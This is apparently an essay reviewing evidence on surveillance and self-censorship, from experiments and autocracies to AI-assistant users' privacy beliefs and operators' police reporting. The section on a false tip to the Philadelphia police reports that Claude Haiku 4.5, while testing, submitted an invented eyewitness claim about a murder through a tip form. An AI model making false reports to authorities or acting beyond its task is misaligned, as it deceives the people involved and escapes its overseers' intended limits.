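Comfort is also mostly a measure of how people feel about doing something, rather than whether they do it. The question about posting opinions was hypothetical. Searching and disclosing came closer to real behaviour, since participants had to find a link or answer a personal question, but they did so at the request of a university they trusted. Someone alone at home with an embarrassing question might react more strongly, or might want the answer badly enough to ignore the risk.

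Festic and colleagues believe they underestimated the chilling effect. All their participants already lived with constant data collection, so the experiment measured only the effect of one more reminder of it. In focus groups with 33 participants, some said they held back more in everyday life than in the study, and nobody said the opposite. But these are again self-reports, from people who had just seen their own results and heard from an expert on the subject.

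Festic and colleagues estimated that the effects of reading articles about surveillance on individuals' comfort with sharing opinions mostly lay between −0.50 and +0.17. If these effects followed a bell curve, about one person in six became more comfortable. Yet when the researchers tried to recruit a focus group of people whom the articles had not chilled, they found none.

### A null result from browser histories

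In *Is knowledge power?*, Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) tested whether lessons about data collection and privacy changed behaviour in an experiment with 500 Austrian students. They used browser histories, which are closer to real conduct than ratings of comfort. Some lessons taught how data collection works (declarative knowledge), and others taught students how to protect themselves (procedural knowledge). The lessons had no significant effect on behaviour. Students who received the factual lessons reported less of a chill over time, which suggests that knowing about surveillance is not enough to chill people.

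One explanation is that the experiment was too small to detect an effect of the size found in Switzerland. The fall of 0.17 points there is about 0.13 standard deviations. In a simple comparison between two groups of 250, a difference that small would reach statistical significance only about a third of the time. Researchers would need roughly 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Measuring the same students repeatedly improves the odds, but the experiment could still have missed a modest chilling effect.

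The students who learned the facts became less inhibited, which sample size does not explain. An accurate account of data collection may be less alarming than what people imagine. A student who learns that advertisers mainly want to sell her shoes knows more about the watcher but has less reason to expect harm. The Swiss articles, however, gave people new reasons to worry. Both results fit the idea that people respond to the consequences they expect, and the Austrian result is evidence against the stronger claim that any increase in awareness makes people hold back.

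### Who holds back more

In the Swiss experiment, women rated their comfort with sharing opinions 0.36 points lower than men did, a gap twice as large as the effect of a surveillance article. Older people and those without a degree were also less comfortable. But Festic and colleagues found no sign that the articles had a larger effect on any of these groups, so surveillance news seems to affect people similarly even if they were less comfortable to begin with. The evidence is fairly good for sharing opinions, because the experiment would almost certainly have detected a difference between the effects on men and women as large as the average effect. The statistical models that would have tested for such differences in searching and disclosing did not work.

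In surveys, by contrast, younger people have been more likely to report changing their behavior or considering it. Rainie and Madden found that 40% of adults under 50 had taken at least one step to hide information, compared with 27% of older adults. Among the American writers in PEN's first survey, 38% of those under 50 had avoided a topic or seriously considered doing so, compared with 23% of older writers. Because younger people do more online, they have more to cut back. A survey that counts changes can therefore find them more affected even if older people were less comfortable all along.

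People who expect the watcher to be interested in them also report more caution. PEN found that 34% of writers who communicated with people abroad at least weekly had avoided a topic or considered doing so, compared with 22% of other writers. In the Pew survey, 38% of those who had heard a lot about the programmes had changed how they used at least one technology, compared with 25% of everyone who had heard of them, with no difference by political party.

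These samples include too few people from the groups with the most to fear to show much about them. Muslims are about 1% of American adults, so a representative sample of 475 would include around five. A small average effect across the whole population could mean that everyone holds back a little, or that a few people say almost nothing.

### Whether the effect lasts

The Swiss participants answered their questions immediately after reading an article, so the fall of 0.17 points is the effect of a fresh reminder. To look for a cumulative effect, Festic and colleagues compared people by the share of surveillance articles they had received. Those who had received a larger share were less comfortable searching, but the relationship was not significant for sharing opinions or disclosing information.

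These results are too imprecise to establish that the effect wears off. Each of the 19 articles had a 70% chance of being about surveillance, so most people received between 11 and 15 surveillance articles and their exposure differed little. Receiving only surveillance articles, rather than none, is estimated to lower comfort with sharing opinions by 0.42 points, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.9 to a slight rise. That range includes no effect, the 0.17-point fall that immediate reactions alone would produce, and a fall several times larger. The result for searching is also weak, because it is one of three tests and would not pass a stricter standard that accounts for multiple testing.

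A lasting chill could even have made the main result look smaller. If an article about surveillance still troubled people three days later, they would also have been less comfortable after the next ordinary article, narrowing the gap in comfort between the two kinds of article.

But comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points over the six weeks, during which the typical participant read 13 articles about surveillance. Willingness to disclose personal information fell, and willingness to search hardly changed. These trends can't be attributed to the articles, because the prompts covered different subjects and people were getting used to the study. They do show that a steady supply of surveillance news did not produce a general increase in self-censorship, at least among people in a democracy who had no particular reason to expect punishment.

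## Surveillance by states that punish speech

Swiss internet users have little reason to think their government will punish them for an opinion, but people in Kazakhstan have more. In January 2022, during mass protests against corruption and inequality, the authorities arrested thousands of people and hundreds died. In 2019, the government had also made people install a certificate that let it decrypt what they sent through the country's largest internet provider. It was active for only about three weeks, but people saw what the state could do. If punishment strengthens a chilling effect, a reminder of surveillance should silence more people in Kazakhstan than in Switzerland.

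*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) describes an experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. At random, some participants read that the government might be able to see what they did online, others read that encryption kept their answers confidential, and the rest read only ordinary instructions. Everyone was then asked whether three things were justified: protesting for political change, helping Russia avoid Western sanctions, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They could also choose "prefer not to answer".

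With ordinary instructions, people refused to answer about 31% of the time. A reminder of surveillance raised this by 3.3 percentage points. The effect was clearest for the question about protests and was not statistically significant for the one about sanctions. The reminder did not change how often people refused to answer a harmless question about working more than 50 hours a week, so it did not simply make them less cooperative.

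Karpa appears to have treated each person's three answers as independent, which makes the result look more precise than it is. But even if everyone had either answered all three questions or refused all three, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, and 3.3 points would still be just statistically significant.

In Kazakhstan, the reminder reduced the share of questions answered from about 69.4% to 66.1%, an odds ratio of 0.86. In the Swiss experiment by Festic and colleagues, the odds ratios were 0.87 for searching and 0.77 for disclosing personal information. By this rough comparison, one more reminder had no larger effect in Kazakhstan than in Switzerland. The experiments differed too much for a closer comparison, since the Swiss participants read whole news articles and answered different questions.

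Reminding people of surveillance also can't show what they had already stopped saying. Nearly a third of the answers were refusals before anyone mentioned surveillance, and some people may have refused out of fear and others because they had no opinion. The reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media, compared with 0.9 points among everyone else. Karpa suggests that better-informed people know which questions are dangerous, but also that the others may already have been refusing so often that the reminder could add few refusals. Promising encryption made no measurable difference, perhaps because people did not believe the promise.

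Arrests, censorship and propaganda were the same for all three groups, so the reminder alone accounts for the 3.3 points. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how much the arrests of 2022 contributed to people's caution. That requires comparing what people said before and after the state punished someone.

### Arrests in Saudi Arabia

*How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (Pan and Siegel, 2020) makes this comparison with Twitter data from January 2010 to January 2017. Pan and Siegel identified 49 well-known Saudis whom the government had imprisoned in connection with their online activity, including clerics, Shia activists and women who campaigned for the right to drive. Of these, 36 still had active accounts, and the government had released 25 early enough for a comparison. Online workers who read Arabic rated tweets about the regime from −1 for criticism to 1 for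 support.

Prison largely silenced the prisoners. They tweeted less in the year after their release than in the year before their arrest. Their average rating went from −0.7 in the month before arrest to 0.15 in the month after release. Over the following year it became negative again, though less so than before. (Saudi law makes political dissent a crime, so much of this is deterrence, not a chilling effect.)

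The arrests did not visibly deter other people. Pan and Siegel matched the prisoners with 14 prominent Saudis who had written similar tweets but were still free. After the arrests, these 14 tweeted as much as before and in the same tone. Twitter users mentioned the prisoners about as often as before and retweeted them more. The prisoners' tweets averaged 13 retweets each in the year before arrest and 60 in the year after release. Google searches for their names also jumped at the time of the arrests but soon fell back.

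Pan and Siegel describe a backlash, in which followers criticised the regime more than before. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that followers kept talking, because the change in their tone was not consistently significant. The researchers also measured tone in a sample of about 30,000 users who had engaged with a prisoner both before and after the arrest, which excludes anyone frightened into dropping the subject. About 19% of all users who had engaged with a prisoner before the arrest never did so again, whether from fear or loss of interest. The matched group has a similar weakness, since at least two of its 14 members had left Saudi Arabia by the time the research appeared.

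Still, a general silence would have reduced the number of mentions, and that number didn't fall. By the inspection arithmetic, an arrest makes other people more careful only if it raises their estimate of their own risk. Prominent Saudi dissidents already knew they could be imprisoned. Ordinary followers had little reason to raise their estimates, because there were so many of them and the government was arresting celebrities. Pan and Siegel therefore expect less backlash where a state makes an example of ordinary users.

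Saudi Arabia has since punished online speech more harshly. Freedom House's *Saudi Arabia* lists prison sentences of several decades for social media posts and a death sentence for one user's online activity. The Twitter data end before this change, so they don't show whether Saudis still post as boldly.

### Hong Kong and Turkey

Hong Kong's national security law of June 2020 soon affected ordinary people. *Fearing the national security law, Hongkongers change their social media habits* (Global Voices, 2020) reports that in the law's first months, police arrested people merely for being near the site of a past protest, and teachers faced punishment for their posts. Police also raided the newspaper Apple Daily and arrested its founder, Jimmy Lai.

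Wang and Mayer (2023), in *Self-Censorship Under Law*, collected 7 million tweets by Hong Kong users and compared the users' activity with that of a random control group. According to a summary of the paper on the website Lantern, after Hong Kong's national security law took effect, these users were about three and a half times as likely as the control group to have deleted old tweets and 33% more likely to have protected their accounts, which hides tweets from everyone except approved followers.

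Hong Kong users also wrote less about politically sensitive subjects, but this is harder to interpret because the mass protests of 2019 had given them an unusual amount to write about. Political tweets would probably have declined afterwards even without a new law, much as interest in terrorism may have faded after the Boston Marathon bombing. Tweets about COVID are better evidence. The control group wrote more about the disease when local infections rose, while Hong Kong users wrote less and less about it from mid-2020, even during the city's large outbreak in March 2022. Wang and Mayer take this as a sign that fear had spread to health. If they are right, it is a chilling effect in the strict sense, since the law did not forbid discussing an epidemic. But the public record would look much the same if the most talkative users had locked their accounts, left Twitter or emigrated.

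In the two-wave Hong Kong survey mentioned earlier, by contrast, the opponents who feared the law became more engaged. Mak, Koo and Rojas (2022) conclude in *Social media engagement against fear of restrictions and surveillance* that these people responded strategically, by restricting who could see their Facebook activity. The data do not prove that fear caused the engagement, because the most committed activists may have had more to fear, more reason to adjust their settings and more to say.

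The two results are compatible. A man who locks his account and keeps arguing with 50 friends disappears from a collection of public tweets but still counts as engaged in a survey. He has substituted private speech for public speech and lost only his audience of strangers. The strangers lose more, because those who privately oppose the government see fewer signs that others do too. A government that fears organised opposition may care more about public silence than about what people tell their friends.

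In Turkey, too, ordinary users face punishment. Freedom House describes long prison sentences for social media posts, orders to block or remove content, and networks of trolls that spread pro-government disinformation. The link that Oz and Yanik found between perceived surveillance and reluctance to give opinions could therefore reflect any of these pressures, not only fear of being watched. Someone who expects the police to read a post probably also expects to be prosecuted or to face a crowd of trolls.

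The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Most people in Turkey censor themselves in phone calls and online* reports a more recent online survey, in which over four in five respondents said that fear of surveillance changed how they spoke on the phone. More than half also said they had faced legal action for expressing their views. That can hardly be true of the whole population, so the survey probably attracted people who were already in trouble. Despite such fear, people protested when the authorities arrested Istanbul's opposition mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, in 2025, and the government responded with a wave of internet blocks. *Discipline and punish* (2025), from the Warsaw research centre OSW, notes that users have found ways around such restrictions.

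### Location tags on Weibo

On 28 April 2022 the Chinese microblogging site Weibo began showing each user's location, by province for people in China and by country for people abroad. Officials presented such tags as a defence against misinformation and foreign interference. *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (2025) analyses comments that Yang and Xu were already recording at the time, every five minutes, under 165 government and media accounts. This captured many comments before censors could delete them, which helps to separate what users chose not to write from what the site removed.

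The tags did not drive away people abroad, whose comments on international news briefly rose from 0.41 to 0.78 per post. Users in China kept commenting on national and international subjects at about the same rate, but their comments on posts that mentioned a Chinese province fell from 8.21 to 0.42 per post.

Yang and Xu doubt that fear of the state was the main cause. They reason that criticising officials in one's own province is riskiest, so locals should have been the most cautious. But outsiders accounted for most of the fall and stayed away, while locals soon returned. Replies that insulted people for where they came from increased sharply, almost entirely between users from different provinces. In one exchange, a user from Fujian brought up the mafia in the north-east, and others retaliated with remarks about Fujian's reputation for fraud.

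The argument depends on the locals' return, because both groups reacted similarly at first. Outsiders' comments fell from 6.10 to 0.42 per post, or 93%, and locals' from 1.85 to 0.15, or 92%. The two later figures add up to more than the 0.42 reported for both groups together, so one may be a misprint. General alarm would explain the data from the first few days just as well as hostility between provinces would. The recordings also cover only about three weeks and only the most prominent comments under official accounts.

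Weibo already knew where its users were connecting from, so the location tags mainly informed other users. In effect, the state exposed users to each other, and other users imposed the penalty. This may still have served the government, since outsiders had written a disproportionate share of the criticism. But some of the criticism seems to have moved to other accounts. *Location, Location, Reaction* (Li, Xu and Guo, 2026) analyzed more than 160,000 Weibo comments and found that the tags reduced negative sentiment under government accounts and increased it under other accounts, especially in reposts.

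In November 2025, X began showing the country where an account is based. Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) warns that this could help governments pursue critics abroad. The Weibo results are a poor guide to what will happen on X, because a foreign government may learn from a tag on X which country a user is in, when it did not already know.

### Informers in East Germany

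The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, relied on surveillance more than any other watcher discussed here. In the 1980s it had about 85,000 employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, who kept their ordinary jobs and reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends. It preferred quiet methods to open persecution. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) studied whether places with more informers still differed from those with fewer after the Stasi was gone.

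Counties had between 12 and 103 active informers per 10,000 residents. A plain comparison of counties would be misleading, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already unusual. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Each Stasi district office decided how heavily to recruit, while Berlin set almost every other policy nationally. The researchers used only the part of the difference in informer numbers between neighbouring counties that reflected how many informers the rest of each district had. They then looked at surveys of people who had lived in these counties in 1989, including those who later moved away.

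The table shows the estimated effect of about 14 more informers per 10,000 residents, which is one standard deviation.

| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- |
| Trust in strangers (2003 and 2008) | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote (2005 and 2009) | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Monthly income | €84 lower, or about 5% |

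These results depend heavily on the border comparison, which assumes that neighbouring counties were alike apart from how many informers they had. Across all counties, people from places with more informers were slightly more trusting, and the relationship turned negative only when the researchers compared neighbouring counties. Their checks support the assumption, since these neighbours did not differ systematically in turnout, unemployment or religion in the 1920s and 1930s, before the Stasi existed.

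Lichter and colleagues' estimates hardly changed when they accounted for how many people the authorities had arrested in each county from 1984 to 1988. Open repression therefore probably doesn't explain the results, but the Stasi had other ways to punish people. It spread damaging stories about them. Students it suspected of disloyalty could lose their chance of a university place, employees could lose a promotion or a job, and their relatives often got into trouble too.

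These penalties could explain part of the loss of income even if people behaved no differently. Lower educational attainment accounts for much of the economic effect. The researchers think distrustful people invested less in their education, but the state may also have kept more people out of university where there were more informers. The results on trust are better evidence of an effect on attitudes. But reluctance to trust strangers in 2003 is not self-censorship, and it may come from having had friends who informed rather than from fear of the state.

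### A watcher who never punishes

All of these governments punished some of the people they watched, so none of this research directly tests whether surveillance alone can keep people afraid. The nearest evidence comes from Switzerland and the United States, where people held back a little even though few of them could have known anyone who had suffered because of a search. They may have been reacting to harm done elsewhere, which can make people fear even a watcher that has never punished anyone. For example, a Swiss woman who reads about abortion bans in American states may become careful with her period-tracking app, although no Swiss official has done anything to her.

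A government's earlier repression can also keep deterring people for some time. EU SEE's *Hong Kong EE Baseline Snapshot* (2025), from a project that monitors conditions for civil society, reports that Hong Kong had no large demonstrations from 2021 to 2024, although the police say they have not refused an application to protest since 2022. This looks like an example of Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, with people no longer applying because they expect trouble. But pandemic limits on gatherings explain part of the absence of demonstrations in the first two years, and EU SEE also describes informal pressure and pre-emptive policing, so the police still pose a threat to protesters even though they have stopped refusing applications.

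East Germany shows how quickly obedience can disappear when people stop believing in the threat. The density of informers was stable throughout the 1980s, so the Stasi was watching about as closely as ever when crowds began to demonstrate in 1989. By the end of the year, protesters were occupying its offices. People now expected less punishment for protesting, although this is inferred from events and nobody measured it. The distrust that surveillance had created lasted much longer.

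A watcher who never punishes can therefore probably sustain a small chilling effect, as long as harm to others keeps the danger believable, but is unlikely to stop people from doing something that matters to them. To be deterred from that, people need to keep hearing about penalties, and the Saudi results suggest that the penalties must fall on people like themselves. The penalty need not be prison, since losing a university place could frighten an East German family. How often people need to hear of a penalty is unknown, because none of these studies compared places by the time since the last punishment.

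## What users of AI assistants believe and do, 2023 to 2026

In late September 2026, sheriff's deputies in Florida arrested a woman over messages she had typed to Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. She allegedly wrote that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office and, a day later, that she had got a new gun (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and human reviewers read them and told the police. The sheriff said she later described using AI like a "diary".

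Users of AI assistants can now read about people whom the police arrested over a chat. This news can change what users type only if it reaches them and they think it could apply to them. Threatening a mass shooting in writing is a crime in Florida, so a person who refrains from it because of the news has been deterred. The news would have a chilling effect if it also stopped a crime novelist from asking about guns, or a man from telling the assistant how angry he is with the police.

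### What operators can see and keep

The operator of an AI assistant is the company or institution that runs it and can read its records or hand them over. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares what the operators of five consumer services told their users in February 2026. The comparison is based on policies, help pages and settings screens, so it shows what the companies reserve the right to do but not how often they do it.

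All five operators reserve the right to have people read conversations. Only Google's Gemini warns users of this on the screen where they type, telling them not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Reviewed chats can remain stored for up to three years after the user deletes them. Operators also use ordinary chats to train later models, and the table shows how much control users have over this use.

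| Service | Training on ordinary chats | Limit on the user's control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | On unless the user turns it off | Rating an answer can release the whole conversation for training |
| Gemini (Google) | Generally on while the user keeps a chat history | Turning it off also stops Google saving chats for later use, though it still stores them for up to 72 hours |
| Claude (Anthropic) | On unless the user turns it off | Leaving it on extends storage from 30 days to five years, unless the user deletes the chat |
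| Grok (xAI) | On unless the user turns it off | Rating an answer can override the user's choice |
| DeepSeek | Allowed by the policy, default unclear | The company mentions an opt-out but does not clearly explain how to use it |

The first four also offer a temporary or private mode, which keeps a chat out of the history and training. Operators can usually still store such chats for a short time and check them for abuse.

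Operators can give records to the police without a court order in some circumstances. OpenAI's (2025) policy on police requests allows this if the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Constantin notes that Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, also covers serious harm to property.

A chat usually reveals more than a search. Christakis gives the example of someone who types "symptoms headache nausea" into a search engine. The same person might tell a chatbot that the headaches have lasted three weeks, that he hasn't told his wife because her mother is ill, and that he can't afford a specialist until next month. If he becomes nervous about who might read the chat, he can still ask about the headaches and leave out the rest. He gets a less useful answer, and a researcher who counted only conversations about headaches would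 not notice that he had held back.

Some assistants keep their operators from reading the conversation. In the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (June 2026), Christakis describes a WhatsApp mode, launched on 13 May 2026, that processes chats inside hardware Meta designed to block its own access. People with enough technical skill can also run a smaller model on their own computer. Both options give worried users a substitute, as DuckDuckGo did for people worried about Google.

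### How users could have found out

The copyright suit that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft exposed far more chats than any police investigation has. *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy* (Lubbe and Epstein, 2025) reports that in May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT queries despite its privacy policies. In December 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs' lawyers 20 million conversations, nearly all from people with no connection to the case. The lawyers soon asked for many more, with identifying details removed.

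On 26 August 2025, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, a long post about people in mental distress. The post told users that a small team reviews the conversations of those who seem to be planning to harm others, and may go to the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI was not reporting people who talked about harming themselves, because it considered these conversations uniquely private. Al-Sibai, writing for the news site Futurism, described users as incensed. Angry posts show that some people heard the news, but not that they changed what they typed.

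After a mass killing in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI came under pressure to report more to the authorities. It had banned the alleged killer's account but had not told the Canadian authorities, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which OpenAI published that April, still refers to an "imminent and credible" risk to others, but adds that the company's criteria are flexible because a user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack.

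Flexible criteria may catch more real threats, but they also make it harder for other users to know what they can safely write. OpenAI acknowledges that people use ChatGPT to discuss fear, anger, fiction and history as well as plans for violence. A novelist can't tell in advance how a reviewer will interpret a scene about a school shooting, just as the prisoner in the earlier example couldn't tell whether the inspector would mistake his humming for talking. Anthropic tells users even less. It has published no threshold for going to the police, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026).

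Courts have treated AI chats as ordinary evidence. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that prosecutors could use what Bradley Heppner, a financial executive under investigation for fraud, had asked Claude about his possible defence. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to consult it. Whitford (2026) concluded in *US order on chatbot privilege underscores lack of privacy for AI conversations* that defendants cannot assume such chats will stay confidential. Christakis considers part of the law unsettled, because another court reached a conflicting decision on whether people who use an AI tool lose the protection that normally covers their preparations for a lawsuit.

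The Washington Post found 12 court cases over two years that cited chatbot logs (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*). The true number is probably higher, since police and litigants don't present everything they collect. One case began when OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man who had spent months describing how he would kill his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty to charges based partly on his messages to her, and a judge sentenced him to eight years of probation.

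In other cases, chats were found through searches of users' own devices, without the operator's involvement. A Missouri student suspected of damaging 17 cars agreed to let police search his phone. They found that on the night of the damage he had asked ChatGPT, "Is there any way they could know it was me". A Michigan salesman being sued by his former employer had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. The question came out when his lawyer volunteered a search of his devices.

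Both men were already worried about investigators, and both typed that worry into chatbot logs that later exposed them. They evidently did not consider that an investigator might read their chats. However, court cases can only include people like them, because someone who thought of the risk and closed the window left no log for a lawyer to find.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. No user was involved, though a reader who saw only the headline might have concluded that Claude informs on its users. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 on 18 July by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

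Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the message that the model submitted through a tip form on a page about the murder. The model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

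The incident is therefore weak evidence about the risk to users, whose chats reach the police through human reviewers. It could still affect what people believe, and a user who thinks an assistant might contact the police by itself has a reason to be careful even if it never does, like a customer who sees a dummy camera. Nobody appears to have asked users what they thought of the story.

### How likely a report is

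In a post on 30 October 2026, OpenAI first disclosed that it had made over 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter, but it gave no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that it also gave no baseline for comparison. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users by that September, so it made roughly one referral for every six million weekly users.

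The risk is negligible for users who ask about recipes or tax, but greater for those whose lawful chats resemble threats. Suppose a million users in a quarter write something that a reviewer could mistake for a plan, and all 200 reports come from this group. Each user then has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being reported. If an answer is worth 1 to a user and a police visit would be a loss of 10,000, the expected loss from asking is 2, so the user has reason not to ask. Users can therefore reasonably avoid a few subjects even when the overall risk is small. The million is an invented figure, and OpenAI has not published the real one.

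Government requests are also rare, but their number is growing. Requests for the content of chats rose from 75 in the second half of 2025 to 146 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Requests for other account data rose from 224 to 620, and emergency requests from 10 to 28. According to its report for the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data from 84 accounts in response to content requests, 307 in response to requests for other account data, and one in response to an emergency request. It turned down the other nine emergency requests or had nothing to disclose.

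In December 2026, South Korean police visited a man who had threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a chat with Claude, after the company passed his data to the FBI. They found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*. Such news may influence people's estimates of the risk more than the totals do, because a single case is easier to remember than a rate of one in six million.

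### What users say they believe

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents considered them more sensitive than emails or social media posts. On average, they doubted that their conversations would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 13% legal matters.

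At least 29% of respondents must have both rated chats as sensitive and discussed their health, because 82% and 47% add up to 129%. The two answers are more consistent than they seem, although the overlap looks like the privacy paradox. People may rate chats as sensitive because they have told ChatGPT about their health. "Health" also covers both a question about vitamins and one about HIV, so a person who asks the first and avoids the second has discussed health but has also held back.

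On average, respondents were unwilling to give a chatbot access to their search history, emails or devices, even in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. But the offer was hypothetical, and refusing it is easier than giving up a tool they use every day.

DuckDuckGo surveyed 1,944 American adults in June 2026. Among AI users, 32% said they had told an AI something they had kept from people such as close friends, parents or doctors. Among self-described enthusiasts, the figure was 56%. Only 25% of respondents knew that courts or the police could demand their chats, and 43% knew none of six facts about how companies store, review or disclose chats.

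DuckDuckGo sells privacy, and the post advertises its chatbot service, Duck.ai. Both main findings, that people confide in chatbots and that they don't know the risks, help to sell that service. The company first says that 43% of parents who use AI had told it something they had "never shared with another person", but later says that they had not told a doctor, therapist, close friend, parent or child. The second claim is weaker, since they might have told a spouse or a sister. The respondents came from an online panel, and the stated margin of error of 2.2 points does not account for the possibility that people who take online surveys are unusually comfortable with technology.

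Other surveys also find that users know little. Christakis cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. Christakis also cites a 2024 Deloitte survey in which 62% of people who used generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. No large, nationally representative survey has yet measured what users believe happens to their chats, according to Christakis.

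If most users don't know that others can demand their chats, their openness is poor evidence that they would stay open if they knew. Suppose 25% of users know, and a fifth of them ask half as many sensitive questions as before. The total number of sensitive questions would fall by only 2.5%, but by 10% if everyone knew and reacted in the same way. But better-informed people may react differently. A third of active AI users knew none of DuckDuckGo's six facts, compared with 43% of all respondents, so active users seem to know slightly more about the risks. They may know more because they use AI more, so these figures don't show whether the knowledge has made them careful.

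### Women asking about reproductive health

Some American users have a specific reason to fear a record of their questions about abortion. Since the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, a number of states have banned it, and prosecutors could use digital records as evidence. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people, recruited from states with and without bans, who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health.

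The participants mentioned government surveillance, profiling and the use of their chats for training, and they thought chatbots were riskier than search engines or period-tracking apps. Most were still willing to share details in exchange for useful answers. The main exception was abortion, though some also held back on other stigmatised subjects, such as sexually transmitted infections and sexual orientation. Few did anything to protect themselves beyond revealing less or deleting data.

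Revealing less is self-censorship, even though Kaleva and colleagues count it as a protective strategy. It also fits the Swiss experiment by Festic and colleagues, which suggested that people respond more to a consequence they can picture than to observation in general. The women knew that the operator could read their questions about both contraception and abortion, but only the questions about abortion could plausibly lead to a prosecution.

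Eighteen interviews can't show how common this is, and the sample probably understates it. Everyone interviewed had already used a chatbot for reproductive health, which excludes any woman too frightened to try. The researchers sent 110 invitations to get the 18 interviews, and someone who feared leaving a record of an abortion had good reason to ignore an invitation to discuss the subject on a video call.

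### Confiding in a machine and being assessed by one

Users find it easier to tell a machine embarrassing things because it seems unable to judge them. They also have reason to hold back, because a person, an employer or the state may be able to read what they write. Christakis summarises experiments in which people disclose intimate information to chatbots at least as readily as to other people, because they feel anonymous and fear judgment less. After a teenager sued several social media companies, the defence obtained the teenager's ChatGPT logs. The teenager's lawyer told Waldvogel and De Vynck that a fifteen-year-old may type things he wouldn't tell a therapist, a parent or a friend.

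However, people are not always more comfortable with a machine than with a person. In four experiments published in 2024, Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek compared reactions to surveillance by an algorithm and by a human. People under algorithmic surveillance tended to feel they had less autonomy, and they criticised the surveillance more. They also performed worse when the task was to generate ideas. Describing the algorithm's purpose as helping people improve, instead of evaluating them, reduced the loss of autonomy and the wish to resist.

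Jonas Goergen and colleagues reported in 2025 that people also present themselves differently when they believe an AI will assess them, for example when applying for a job. They emphasised their analytical side and played down their intuition and emotions, compared with people who expected a human assessor. They seem to have assumed that an AI would rate analytical traits more highly. This is closer to conformity than to silence, since the applicants said as much as before but adjusted it to a standard they had guessed.

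The findings on confiding and on assessment are compatible if people's willingness to disclose depends on whether a decision follows. A man who tells a chatbot about his drinking expects only a reply. If he thinks the same words will go into a job assessment, the machine's lack of feelings about him no longer protects him, and he may find an algorithm harder to persuade than a person. On this view, people would confide less in an assistant if they came to believe that their words could reach someone who makes decisions about them. At work, their words may already reach such a person, since employers can read the accounts they provide.

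Tran and colleagues tested part of this idea and did not find the expected effect. They showed each respondent 30 short scenarios in which someone shared the respondent's ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios randomly varied the recipient, such as a hospital, an insurance company, a technology company or a government agency, and the purpose, which ranged from assessing mental health to fighting terrorism. Neither made a detectable difference to how appropriate respondents thought the sharing was, but consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details did.

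One explanation is that respondents object to any sharing they haven't agreed to, so a worse recipient can't lower their rating much further. Another is that the scenarios named no consequence and only a vague recipient, such as "a government agency" rather than a prosecutor in a state that bans abortion. Respondents were also judging whether the sharing was acceptable, so they might have given a hospital and the police the same rating and still have typed less if they had expected the police to read their messages.

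### What growth in use can show

The news has not stopped most people from using AI assistants. Tran and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 400 million in 2025, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in September 2026, a year after it told users about its reports to the police. Growth this fast would have been unlikely if large numbers of people had become too frightened to use an assistant at all.

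Growth in the number of users is almost no evidence of whether people are avoiding particular subjects. If one in 100 of the original 400 million users asked about abortion in a given week, that would be 4 million people. If fear then halved the share to one in 200, 6 million of 1.2 billion users would still ask. The operator would see a 50% rise in the number of people asking about abortion, even though half of those who would otherwise have asked were avoiding the subject.

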